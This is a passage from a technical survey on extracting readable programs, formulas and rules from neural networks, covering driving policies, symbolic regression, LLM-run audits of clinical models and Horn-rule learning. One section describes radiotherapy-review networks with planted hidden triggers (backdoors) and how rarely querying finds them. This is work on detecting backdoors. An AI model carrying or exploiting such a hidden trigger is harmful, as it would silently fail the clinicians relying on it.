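4. It returns to step 2 with the new program.

This lets PROPEL improve a program with gradient descent, even though gradient descent does not work on if-statements directly. PROPEL also works with trees. The program it found for acceleration has the same structure as the one above, with targets of 0.45 and 0.39 and a wider central band.

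The next table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 runs and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed. "Crash" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

| Track | Network | Program, NDPS | Program, PROPEL | Tree, VIPER | Tree, PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 (24%) | 108.3 (24%) | 93.7 (4%) | 83.6 (24%) | 78.3 (4%) |
| E-Road | 89.7 (28%) | 126.8 (28%) | 119.2 (4%) | 87.5 (28%) | 79.4 (4%) |
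| Aalborg | 101.1 (40%) | 163.3 (40%) | 147.3 (12%) | 110.6 (40%) | 109.8 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 124.6 (16%) | crash (68%) | 118.8 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 256.6 (16%) | crash (92%) | 236.0 (36%) |

The policies produced by NDPS and VIPER crashed exactly as often as the networks they copied. PROPEL's programs and trees crashed less often and were faster on every track, partly because PROPEL started from a hand-written controller that never crashed. That controller was slow, however, taking 313 seconds to complete a lap of G-Track. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

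PROPEL trains a readable policy rather than explaining an existing network. The network in its final round has learned to make small corrections to a program, and may behave quite differently from one trained without that restriction.

### Do programs generalise better than networks?

In the 2018 experiments, the programs seemed to do much better than the networks on unfamiliar tracks. Verma and colleagues tested each driver on two tracks it had not trained on, four tracks in all. The networks crashed on all four, after 1,608 to 3,232 metres, while the NDPS programs completed them all.

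PROPEL's results were more mixed. Five tracks give 20 ways to train on one and test on another. The programs could usually finish in 10 of these cases and the networks in 2. However, 8 of the cases involve networks trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, and those networks mostly crashed even on the track they were trained on. In the other 12, the programs could usually finish in 5 and the networks in 2. In the 2 cases where the networks could finish, they were faster than the programs.

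In June 2025, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues re-examined these and other comparisons in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They suspected that the programs coped with sharper bends because they drove more slowly. The networks had trained on a reward for forward speed, minus penalties for sideways movement and distance from the centre line. Rajabpour and colleagues halved the weight of forward speed, so that driving slowly lost less reward, and trained new networks. The table compares their results with those from 2018. The brackets show how many of the networks that had learned to complete their training track also completed the new one.

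| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

A network can therefore generalise on these tracks, and much of the earlier gap came from the reward. But the cautious networks were hard to train: only 13 of 30 learned to complete CG-Speedway-1, and 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. The NDPS programs generalised without a new reward, even though they copied networks that crashed on the new tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would lose this advantage if the search could find faster programs, but nobody has shown this.

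If a program finishes a track on which its network crashes, the two must act differently there. The program drives better because it does not copy the network faithfully, so it would mislead anyone who used it to predict how the network behaves on a new track.

Rajabpour and colleagues also re-examined two tasks in which other search methods had produced the programs without copying a trained network. In Karel, a simulated robot learns tasks on small grids and then must perform them on a 100 × 100 grid. Earlier networks had mostly failed on the large grid. They had either received the whole grid as input or used a recurrent design that was hard to train. A simpler network that received only the neighbouring squares and its own last action scored a perfect 1.00 on the large grid in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two. Both scored almost zero on the fifth task.

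The other task was leaving a parking space, with less room between the neighbouring cars in the test than in training. The networks' average success rate fell from 86% in training to 18% in the test, and the programs' fell from 26% to 16%. The programs were more reliable in the test, where 2 of 30 solved all 100 cases and none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that a fair test of programs should use problems that require something networks struggle to learn, such as keeping a list of places still to visit. They propose a maze with few walls, where following the right-hand wall does not work. A recurrent network scored 0.09 on a small version and 0.11 on a large one. A search using a language model, described in the next section, wrote a standard path-finding program that scored 1.00 on both. However, the comparison uses a single run of that search, and the program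 assumes the agent can jump between distant squares.

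## Formulas and code found by search or written by language models

NDPS searches for a program among those the user's sketch permits. Symbolic regression similarly searches for a short mathematical formula that fits a list of inputs and outputs, such as queries and a network's answers to them. More recently, researchers have used language models to write formulas and programs, and to choose the queries.

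### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression often uses a genetic algorithm, which works as follows.

1. It generates random formulas from the inputs, numbers and a list of permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication and logarithms.
2. It gives each formula a score that combines its error on the network's answers with its length.
3. It makes new formulas from the best ones by changing a part of one or swapping parts between two.
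4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the best score stops improving or time runs out.

In the running example, suppose the search looks for a formula for the unit's sum s, which can be calculated from the unit's unrounded output. The table compares four candidates. Each number, letter and operation counts as one symbol. A candidate's score is its mean squared error over the eight rows plus a penalty for each symbol, and the search picks the candidate with the lowest score.

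| Formula | Symbols | Mean squared error | Score, penalty 0.5 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 12.5 | 14 |
| 4a − 2 | 5 | 8 | 10.5 | 18 |
| 4(a + b) − 4 | 7 | 4 | 7.5 | 18 |
| 4(a + b + c) − 6 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 18 |

The exact formula scores best with a penalty of 0.5, but with a penalty of 2 the constant 0 scores best, which is useless as a description of the network. The result changes at 1.5. To avoid choosing a penalty in advance, the user can keep the best formula of each length and compare them afterwards.

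### Fitting the parts of a network separately

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of inputs and operations, so a direct search is impractical for most networks. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, reduced the search by fitting a formula to each part of a network separately. Suppose a network computes one function of the outputs of another, and each function could be any of a billion formulas. There are 10^18 possible pairs of formulas, but finding each function separately requires searching only two billion formulas.

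They used graph networks, which can predict how interacting particles move. Such a network contains three smaller ones:

- the message function takes two particles and returns a list of numbers, called a message;
- the node function takes one particle and the sum of the messages sent to it, and returns, for example, the particle's acceleration;
- the global function combines all the messages and particles into a property of the whole system, such as its energy.

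Cranmer and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the inputs and outputs of these functions. The method is decompositional because it reads values inside the network.

Extracting formulas from a network part by part works only if each part computes something that has a short formula. In Newtonian mechanics, a message could be the force between two particles, and the node function could divide the total force by the mass. But when messages had 100 numbers and no constraint, the true forces explained at most 3.6% of the variation in the most variable of those numbers. Limiting messages to two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the simulated space, raised the figure to at least 94.7% in all eight simulations compared. Penalising large messages during training worked about as well in six simulations but failed completely in the two with charged particles. The networks therefore had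 to be designed or trained with extraction in mind.

Cranmer and colleagues used such networks to recover known force laws and find a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in a simulation. They report that the formulas predicted unfamiliar data better than the network. However, after replacing the network's parts with formulas, they refitted the constants to the original data. This suits their goal of finding physical laws, but it can make the formulas less faithful to the network.

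### Replacing the search with a transformer

A genetic algorithm must search from scratch for each network. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (November 2026) instead trained a transformer to write the formula directly. They generated 450,100 random formulas and computed each one's outputs on random inputs. The transformer learned to reproduce a formula from 64 of its input-output pairs, so training it did not require any neural networks to copy.

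The researchers tested the transformer on simulated creatures that eat grass on a grid. Each creature has a small network that takes 11 inputs, such as its age and the amount of grass in each direction, and chooses one of five actions. For each of 243 creatures, they queried the network on 1,024 random inputs, using half for extraction and half for testing. The transformer took 0.6 or 4.1 seconds per network, depending on the settings. On average, its formulas matched the networks' actions more often than those from a genetic algorithm that ran for 45 minutes. Training the transformer took about 28 hours on one GPU.

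In one case, from a preliminary experiment, the transformer returned

argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age),

where argmax picks the position of the largest value and the fourth position means "move down". The creature moves towards the most grass among the first three directions, but moves down if its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, is larger than all three amounts. The formula gave the network's action for 509 of 512 random inputs, a fidelity of 99.4%.

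On random inputs, age is the largest of the four values about a quarter of the time. A young creature's age is close to zero, so it would rarely move down unless there was hardly any grass. Fidelity could therefore be quite different on the states that creatures encounter. The 243 networks may also have been unusually easy to describe, because the researchers had kept only creatures that usually chose the action that gained the most energy.

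### Banks of programs revised by a language model

A language model can replace the random changes in an evolutionary search. It writes or revises programs, a scoring program tests them, and the results guide the next revision. The search that solved the maze in the previous section scored programs by how well they performed the task. A search meant to copy a network has to score them by how well they agree with the network instead.

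*Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to POMO and LEHD, two networks that plan routes one stop at a time. The two tasks are to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities and to plan deliveries for a vehicle that has to return to the depot when it runs out of goods.

The extracted model consists of a set of programs and a small neural network called a router. Each program scores every possible next stop, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The router assigns each program a weight that depends on the current state, and the model's output is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities.

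Training alternates between the router and the programs. Gradient descent adjusts the router to bring the average closer to the original network's probabilities. For each program, the method then selects states in which the program's first choice differs from the network's, with priority for those where the program has a large weight and its probabilities are furthest from the network's. A language model uses these failures to rewrite the program. When progress stalls, it also writes new programs for states that no existing program handles correctly, and the method removes programs that contribute almost nothing.

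The table compares the bank with a decision tree built on hand-crafted features and with the better of two single programs written by language models. Agreement is the share of steps on the network's routes where the copy and the network have the same first choice. Extra cost is how much worse the copy's routes are than the network's when both always take their first choice.

| Network, number of stops | Agreement, bank | Agreement, tree | Agreement, single program | Extra cost, bank | Extra cost, tree |
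|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| round trip: POMO, 50 | 94.8% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 3.0% | 16.5% |
| round trip: POMO, 100 | 94.1% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 3.8% | 20.1% |
| round trip: LEHD, 100 | 94.7% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 2.6% | 20.1% |
| deliveries: POMO, 50 | 85.8% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 2.9% | 26.0% |
| deliveries: POMO, 100 | 86.5% | 69.2% | 67.8% | 3.9% | 28.6% |
| deliveries: LEHD, 100 | 85.1% | 66.9% | 64.8% | 3.5% | 21.9% |

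Agreement of 85% on round trips is less impressive than it looks, because going to the nearest unvisited city matched about 83% of the steps in a set of good routes that Duan and colleagues analysed. The programs are most informative about the other steps. One, for example, favours isolated cities that would require a long detour if left until later.

To test such explanations, the researchers made a city less isolated and measured how often the preference for visiting it next fell. The preference fell in 71% of cases for the bank and 76% for the network, which suggests that the explanation also holds, at least in part, for the network. For round trips of 500 cities, far more than POMO had trained on, the bank's routes were about 15% shorter than POMO's, so the two cannot have been choosing the same routes.

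The full bank for POMO with 100 cities contains 537 program statements. A simplified version has eight programs and 51 statements, and its routes are 0.58% longer than the network's when both can try several routes, compared with 0.03% for the full bank. A person could read 51 statements, but the router that chooses between the programs is still a neural network, so a reader can see which program had the largest weight at a given step but not why it did.

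### A blinded audit through queries alone

A language model can also carry out the whole extraction, choosing the queries and then writing the formula. In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on this task in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained models on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Each model used 25 facts about a patient to predict either death alone or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. For each outcome, they trained a neural network, a logistic regression and two models built from many small trees or step functions.

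This gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang made three copies of each and planted one flaw in each copy, for a total of 32 models. The flaws changed the model's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. There were three kinds:

- the model predicts too low a risk for a subgroup, with log-odds reduced by 1, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%;
- the effect of a known risk factor is reversed;
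- the log-odds jump up or down by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

Astra audited each model three times without knowing whether it had a flaw. Its only tool ran short calculations and returned the model's log-odds for any inputs Astra chose. Liu and Yang checked the tool calls for attempts to look inside the model and found none in the query-only runs. An audit typically took 16 minutes and 12 calls, each of which could query many inputs.

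Queries can expose all three kinds of flaw. A program can find a reversed risk factor by switching that factor on and off for many patients and averaging the change in the prediction. It can find a step by varying one input gradually and looking for a jump in the prediction. It can find a mistreated subgroup by fitting a simple formula to the predictions and looking for groups in which the formula is consistently too high or too low.

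Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed a risk factor with a fairly small effect. Because the three audits of each model always had the same outcome, this is effectively 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. A program written by Liu and Yang found all 24 flaws, but it had an advantage because they designed it for these kinds of flaw and gave it a list of known risk factors. The instructions to Astra also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment does not show how well Astra would find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

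### Long formulas and long lists of problems

Each audit also produced a surrogate, a formula meant to reproduce the model's log-odds. It could contain multiples of single inputs, products of two inputs, and hinge terms of the form β × max(x − k, 0), which are zero up to x = k and then follow a straight line. Liu and Yang measured how well it matched the model with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between formula and model) / (sum of squared differences between the model's outputs and their mean).

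R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula that always returns the mean. Astra's formulas had a mean R² of 0.976 on later patients, compared with 0.959 for formulas an analyst had fitted. But Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not read such a formula at a glance. They did not compare formulas of equal length, so the extra terms may partly explain the higher score.

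Only eight of the 32 models were neural networks, and these were the hardest to match. For these eight, Astra's formulas had a mean R² of 0.941 and gave log-odds that were off by 0.27 on average. An error of that size would change a predicted risk of 50% to 57% or 43%.

Astra also reported many problems besides the planted flaws. Of 1,132 reports, a program could check 1,089, and 655 of these (60%) failed. A report of a step or subgroup passed only if the step or subgroup changed the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a report of a reversed risk factor passed only if the factor's average effect was negative. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, and they looked more closely at the failures after seeing the results.

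| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Real but below 0.25 | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abrupt step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| effect in the wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| mistreated subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| all | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Liu and Yang counted a report as "real but below 0.25" if the effect had the reported direction and at least half the reported size, and as "true for some patients" if it held for at least 5% of the training patients. By these rules, only 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. The rate ranged from 9% for steps to 55% for effects in the wrong direction. Many of the steps came from models that consist of step functions, so small steps are normal in them. Because they chose the rules after seeing the reports, the 15% is less reliable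 than the original 60%.

When Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. But it also listed problems in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of those the first problem listed was not in the model. A user who did not know whether a model was flawed would therefore have to check even the first item, which takes only a few more queries.

Querying a model cannot show whether a pattern in it also exists in patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% held for patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. A formula can match a model closely and still describe mostly noise the model has learned.

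### Queries compared with weights

In early November 2026, Takehi and co-authors claimed in a widely discussed report that Astra could read and write the weights of small networks directly. Liu and Yang tested whether seeing the weights helps in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), which preceded their stroke study. They trained networks on simulated patients and planted a relationship in most of them, such as a risk that stayed level until a laboratory value reached 6 and then rose.

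Astra had to find the relationship either with the weights in the prompt and no tools, with a calculator that held the weights and could run the network, or with a calculator that could only query the network. The table shows how often it succeeded with standard instructions for the runs without tools.

| Weights in the network | Weights, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with queries only |
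|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With a calculator, access to the weights made no measurable difference. The difference was also small in the stroke study, where Astra's formulas for the two clean neural networks had a mean R² of 0.951 when the tool had the weights and 0.947 with queries alone.

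The larger networks required too much arithmetic for Astra to do without tools. In the failed attempts, Astra calculated how the output changed around one typical patient and assumed that it changed at the same rate for everyone else. If the risk starts to rise at a laboratory value of 6, a straight line based on the slope at 5 misses the rise, but a few queries can reveal it because the risk increases more between 5 and 9 than between 1 and 5.

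These networks had at most 20 inputs and changed smoothly, which makes them easy to explore with queries. Weights might help more when a flaw affects very few inputs. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested this with small networks that decide whether a physicist has to review a request for a radiotherapy plan. A request needs review if it breaks any of four rules. The researchers planted flaws in 18 networks. In 12 of them, training had taught the network to overlook one rule, and in three it had shifted a threshold. The other three had a hidden trigger that made them overlook missing data if the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

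Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which saw only the rules and the weights and had no tools, named the broken rule in all 15 networks without a trigger. It found only one of the three triggers. Unless pressed for a verdict, it recognised only two of five healthy networks as correct. Nusrat and Nusrat report that black-box testing found the overlooked rules and shifted thresholds faster. Triggers are hard to find by querying for the same reason as the single string of binary digits. In the researchers' uniform test sample, about one request in 400 would have had both missing data and a volume in that range, so 150 random queries would have about a 31% chance of including one.

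### Reading weights without running the network

The closest match between a network and an extracted program came from reading weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked the language models Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate a network that plays the video game Breakout into Python. Both models had the network's weights and the game's rules and source code. They could use a program to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network. Each wrote a program that chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both models, the network works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, without taking the bricks into account.

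However, Astra had written this network's weights from a description of the game instead of training it on data, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. A network trained on the game has almost no zero weights. The experiment therefore recovered a program from a network that already had a program's structure, and does not show that the same is possible for trained networks.

Goworek and colleagues tested Astra on networks they had trained themselves and found that it could identify where objects appear in a game but often not what the actions do. From the weights of a network that plays Whac-A-Mole, it identified the game and located all nine holes, but it wrongly inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it. The player has to stand on the mole and choose "do nothing". Querying the network on a state where the player stands on a mole would show which action it chooses.

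A language model that cannot run the network may guess from what it remembers from elsewhere. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers without naming the images or labels. One network had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs of animals and vehicles, but Ahmed had changed the order of its labels. Opus 5.5 found that four of the outputs belonged together but did not recognise them as the vehicles. It named the outputs in the usual order, mistaking cars and trucks for deer and horses, and all nine pairs of labels it interpreted were wrong.

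Another network classified satellite images by type of land and was 99.57% accurate. Opus 5.5 described it, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but labelled that output "frog" instead of "trees". Many of the calculations behind such descriptions are correct, so the errors can be hard to spot by reading the descriptions.

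Queries can expose a mistake like this only if someone chooses suitable inputs. The satellite network has to assign one of its six labels to every picture, even a picture of an animal, so a photograph of a green frog might well activate the output for trees and seem to confirm the wrong description.

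## Propositional rules learned with membership and equivalence queries

The extracted model can also be a set of if-then rules. A Horn rule has only positive conditions and at most one conclusion, such as "if penguin, then bird". A Horn rule without a conclusion forbids a combination of conditions, such as being a penguin and being able to fly. A Horn formula is a set of Horn rules, and it outputs yes if an input obeys every rule and no otherwise.

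These rules are propositional, so each feature is either true or false and a rule cannot refer to objects or the relations between them. In *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses*, Angluin, Frazier and Pitt (1992) call such formulas a "toy" model of the logic programming language Prolog.

Reasoning with Horn rules is fast because a program never has to consider alternatives. To find what follows from known facts, it looks for a rule whose conditions are all among them, adds the rule's conclusion, and repeats until nothing new appears. With 20 features, this takes at most 20 additions. A rule such as "if a, then b or c" would require the program to consider both possibilities, and 20 such rules could produce more than a million combinations.

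### Rules from rejected and accepted inputs

The algorithm of Angluin and colleagues assumes that some Horn formula matches the oracle exactly. It starts with no rules and an empty list of rejected inputs (those for which the oracle answers no). After each equivalence query, it handles the counterexample as follows.

1. If the oracle accepts the counterexample, the algorithm removes every rule that the counterexample breaks.
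2. If the oracle rejects it, the algorithm intersects it with each input on the list, keeping only the features that are yes in both. Membership queries show which of these intersections the oracle also rejects.
3. The algorithm replaces the first listed input for which the intersection is shorter and still rejected. If there is none, it adds the counterexample to the end of the list.
4. After a change to the list, it rebuilds the rules. Each listed input supplies one set of conditions, namely all its yes features. The algorithm pairs these with every possible conclusion, which can be any feature that is no in that input, or "impossible".

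In an example by Angluin and colleagues, inputs have four features, and the oracle accepts inputs that satisfy two rules, ab → c ("if a and b, then c") and ac → d. The table shows which features are "yes" in each counterexample. The last two rows omit rules that further accepted inputs would remove.

| Counterexample | Oracle | Step taken | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | rejects | add abc to the list | abc → d, abc → impossible |
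| a, b, c, d | accepts | remove the rule it breaks | abc → d |
| a, b, d | rejects | replace abc with the intersection ab, which the oracle rejects | ab → c, ab → d |
| a, c | rejects | add ac to the list, because the oracle accepts its intersection with ab | ab → c, ab → d, ac → d |

The result is equivalent to the oracle's two rules, because ab → d follows from them.

Intersection works because two inputs that break the same rule both meet its conditions and lack its conclusion, so their intersection breaks the rule too. Intersection also removes irrelevant features from the conditions. Suppose the only rule is that a is impossible, and there are 20 other features. Without intersection, the algorithm might need a separate rule for each of the 184,756 inputs that combine a with exactly ten of the others. With it, at most ten replacements reduce the conditions to a alone. Angluin and colleagues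 show that the seemingly simpler method of switching off features one at a time can rediscover the same rule forever.

For m rules on n features, an improved version needs at most m(2n + 1) + 1 equivalence queries and m²(n + 1) membership queries. For ten rules on 20 features, the limits are 411 equivalence queries and 2,100 membership queries, although there are more than a million possible inputs. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn every Horn formula exactly using only equivalence queries or only membership queries.

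### When no Horn formula fits

If two inputs obey a Horn rule, so does their intersection. If the intersection meets the rule's conditions, both inputs meet them too, so the conclusion is true in both and hence in their intersection. The inputs that a Horn formula accepts are therefore closed under intersection.

A network's accepted inputs need not have this property. The running example, "at least two of a, b and c", accepts ab and ac but rejects their intersection, a. If the algorithm receives a as a counterexample, it creates the rules a → b, a → c and a → impossible. It then removes the last two rules because the network accepts ab, and the first because the network accepts ac. No rules remain, so the algorithm can receive a as a counterexample again. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loop.

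Blum and colleagues therefore aim for the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that every accepted input obeys. The envelope accepts every input the network accepts, plus all intersections of those inputs. The table compares the envelopes of the running example and its negation.

| | At least two of a, b, c | At most one of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the network accepts | ab, ac, bc, abc | a, b, c, all-no |
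| Inputs added by intersection | a, b, c, all-no | none |
| Envelope | no rules | ab → impossible, ac → impossible, bc → impossible |
| Fidelity, all rows equally likely | 50% | 100% |

For the running example, intersections produce every input, so the envelope has no rules and accepts everything. Three rules, however, describe the example's negation perfectly. The two functions differ only in which answer counts as "accept", so it makes sense to extract an envelope for each answer.

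### Learning the envelope

To avoid the endless loop, the algorithm of Blum and colleagues also records the accepted counterexamples. Any Horn rule that excludes a also excludes ab or ac, so once the algorithm has recorded both, it adds a temporary rule that isn't Horn, "if a, then b or c". This rule excludes only the input a, which then can't be a counterexample again. At the end, the algorithm discards the temporary rules and returns the Horn rules.

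The number of queries depends on k, the number of inputs that the envelope accepts but the network rejects. If the envelope has m rules, the proven limits are (2n + 1)(m + k) counterexamples and (n + 1)(m + k)² membership queries. These are polynomial if k is small, but k can grow exponentially with the number of features. With 20 equally likely yes/no features, an envelope with 99% fidelity has a k of about 10,500. The limit on membership queries is then more than two billion, far more than the number of inputs.

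No method is likely to learn envelopes quickly in every case, because Blum and colleagues prove that the task is at least as hard as learning arbitrary formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of conditions or their negations, and it can express any yes/no function. In the proof, they give every feature a partner that stands for its negation, such as a′ for "not a". The clause "a or b" then becomes the Horn rule a′b′ → impossible, and every other clause can be rewritten in the same way.

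The requirement that at least one of a and a′ be yes is not a Horn rule, so the new function is not a Horn formula. Its envelope still contains enough rules to reconstruct the original CNF, so a fast method for learning envelopes would also learn any CNF quickly. Feldman's hardness result for DNFs makes such a method implausible, because the negation of a CNF is a DNF.

### Rules about gender in BERT and RoBERTa

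Blum and colleagues tested the approach on two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, the older language models that TREPAC's trees also describe. These models take sentences as input, so a lookup table translated 26 yes/no features into words. Five features gave a person's period of birth, nine the place of birth, ten the occupation and two the gender, with at most one yes in each group. For example, the features "after 1970", "Africa", "dancer" and "female" became the sentence "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer." If the period, place or occupation had no yes, the sentence described it as unknown.

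The sentence omitted the gender and had a blank, which the model filled with "he" or "she". The membership query returned yes if the pronoun matched the input's gender. The rule "nurse and male → impossible" therefore means that the model never chooses "he" for a nurse.

Blum and colleagues used random inputs to simulate the equivalence queries, with a limit of 50, 100 or 200 simulated queries per run. They ran the algorithm ten times for each model and limit. The table shows some of the rules found with a limit of 200.

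| Rule | Model | Runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| nurse and male → impossible | all four | 10 |
| priest and female → impossible | all four | 10 |
| mathematician and female → impossible | all four | 10 |
| lawyer and female → Australia | BERT-large | 10 |
| diplomat and female → Oceania | RoBERTa-large | 10 |
| fashion designer, female and born 1875–1925 → impossible | BERT-base | 8 |
| dancer, male and Europe → impossible | BERT-base | 7 |

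According to the fourth rule, BERT-large chose "she" for a lawyer only when the place was Australia. Most of the reliable rules involved only gender and occupation. With a limit of 100, the rules found in at least seven runs for the two smaller models excluded women from six occupations but men only from nursing. Blum and colleagues conclude that the bias against women is more widespread than the bias against men.

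The link with occupation was expected, because Blum and colleagues had chosen the ten occupations for their clear gender bias in an earlier test of the same models. The rules on period and place are more informative, but they may depend on how the sentences are worded. Blum and colleagues cite work in which changing the tense of such a sentence changed how strongly a model linked gender with occupation.

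As in the TREPAC experiment, querying every sentence once would have been simpler, because the lookup table can produce only 660. Checking the rule about nurses takes just 60 sentences. A run limited to 200 equivalence queries took 12 to 16 hours on average. Ozaki and colleagues point out that this limit leaves the extracted rules without a PAC guarantee.

### Inputs with missing values

Real records often have missing values, so Persia and Ozaki (2022), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, allow features to be unknown. A partial input satisfies a formula if at least one way of filling in the unknown values satisfies it. Their method adapts an algorithm from Frazier and Pitt's *Learning from Entailment* (1993), which learns a formula from statements that do or do not follow from it.

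They used the records of 165 liver-cancer patients, only eight of which were complete. They divided each measurement into low, middle and high, and added a negated version of every feature, making 204 features in total. They then turned the records into Horn rules and trained a network to recognise whether a randomly generated partial input obeyed those rules. The network had therefore learned from a Horn formula, which is an unusually favourable case.

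With a limit of 100 equivalence queries, the extracted rules disagreed with the network on 5.8% of random inputs. But the network accepted most random inputs, so an empty set of rules, which accepts everything, might also have had high fidelity. Extraction took about 60 hours, compared with 120 for a decision tree. The extracted rules had around 40 conditions each, too many to read easily.

The large random samples may have contributed to the long running time. Basing the sample size on the number of possible Horn formulas would have required more than 10^60 inputs per equivalence query, so Persia and Ozaki used a smaller sample of at least 70,000. Angluin's formula from the section on choosing queries gives only 1,447 inputs for the hundredth query at ε = δ = 0.05, if each query uses a new sample. Larger samples can still help to find rare rejected inputs.

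### General knowledge from language models

Membership queries can also test which statements about the world a language model labels as true. In *Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs* (2024), Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi asked GPT-3.5 and four open models whether statements from five small ontologies were true. An ontology formally describes the categories in a field, with statements such as "every A is a B", which is a Horn rule with one condition.

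The answers caused two problems that do not arise with a classifier. Some contained both "true" and "false", or neither, so the program recorded them as unknown. Others were inconsistent, because a model accepted several statements but did not accept another that followed from them. Magnini and colleagues suggest counting everything that follows from the accepted statements as accepted. This restores consistency, but one false statement can then cause others to be accepted.

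Consistency alone is weak evidence of quality. The smaller Llama 2 model was consistent largely because it accepted almost everything. It accepted 104 of the 106 statements that the ontologies contained or implied, with only one inconsistency. But when the researchers queried it about all pairs of named categories, 76–82% of the statements it accepted were not in the ontology. For GPT-3.5, the share was 56–72%.

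*PAC Learning of Concept Inclusions for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (Obiedkov and Sertkaya, 2025) presents a PAC method for ontologies based on the 1992 Horn algorithm. It lists a language model, a human expert and a dataset as possible oracles. In the experiments, choosing questions about categories that occur together in a dataset usually recovered many more of the correct conclusions about that dataset than choosing questions uniformly. A known ontology supplied all the answers, so the results do not show how a language model's mistakes would affect the method.

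## First-order logic programs

A propositional rule can only combine features from a fixed list. First-order rules also have variables, which stand for objects, and can state relations between those objects. Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues (2022), in *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors*, show the difference with a classic problem about goods trains. Two trains each have a short car and a closed car, but only the first train has a car that is both. The features "has a short car" and "has a closed car" are true of both trains, so no rule built from these two features can tell the trains apart. A first-order rule can, written here in Prolog's notation:

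```
p(Train) :- has_car(Train, Car), short(Car), closed(Car).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", commas mean "and", and capitalized words are variables. The named properties and relations, such as short and has_car, are predicates. The rule holds for a train if at least one of its cars meets all the conditions. Propositional rules would need an extra feature for each car position, such as "car 1 is short and closed", to express the same condition, and they could do so only up to some maximum number of cars.

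A first-order rule can also refer to itself. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) gives a program of two rules that finds the last item of a list. If the list has one item, that item is the last. Otherwise, its last item is the same as that of the list without its first item. These two rules work for lists of any length, whereas a program without self-reference would need a separate rule for each length.

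### Building clauses from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns such rules, called clauses, from positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, which consists of facts and definitions for the predicates the clauses may use. Together with this background knowledge, the learned clauses should imply every positive example and no negative one. In extraction, the inputs the network accepts are the positive examples, and those it rejects are the negative ones.

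*Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2019) summarises FOIL, a popular ILP algorithm that Quinlan published in 1990.

1. It starts with a clause that has no conditions and therefore covers every example.
2. It tries each condition that it could add and keeps the one with the best score.
3. It repeats step 2 until the clause covers no negative examples or reaches a maximum length.
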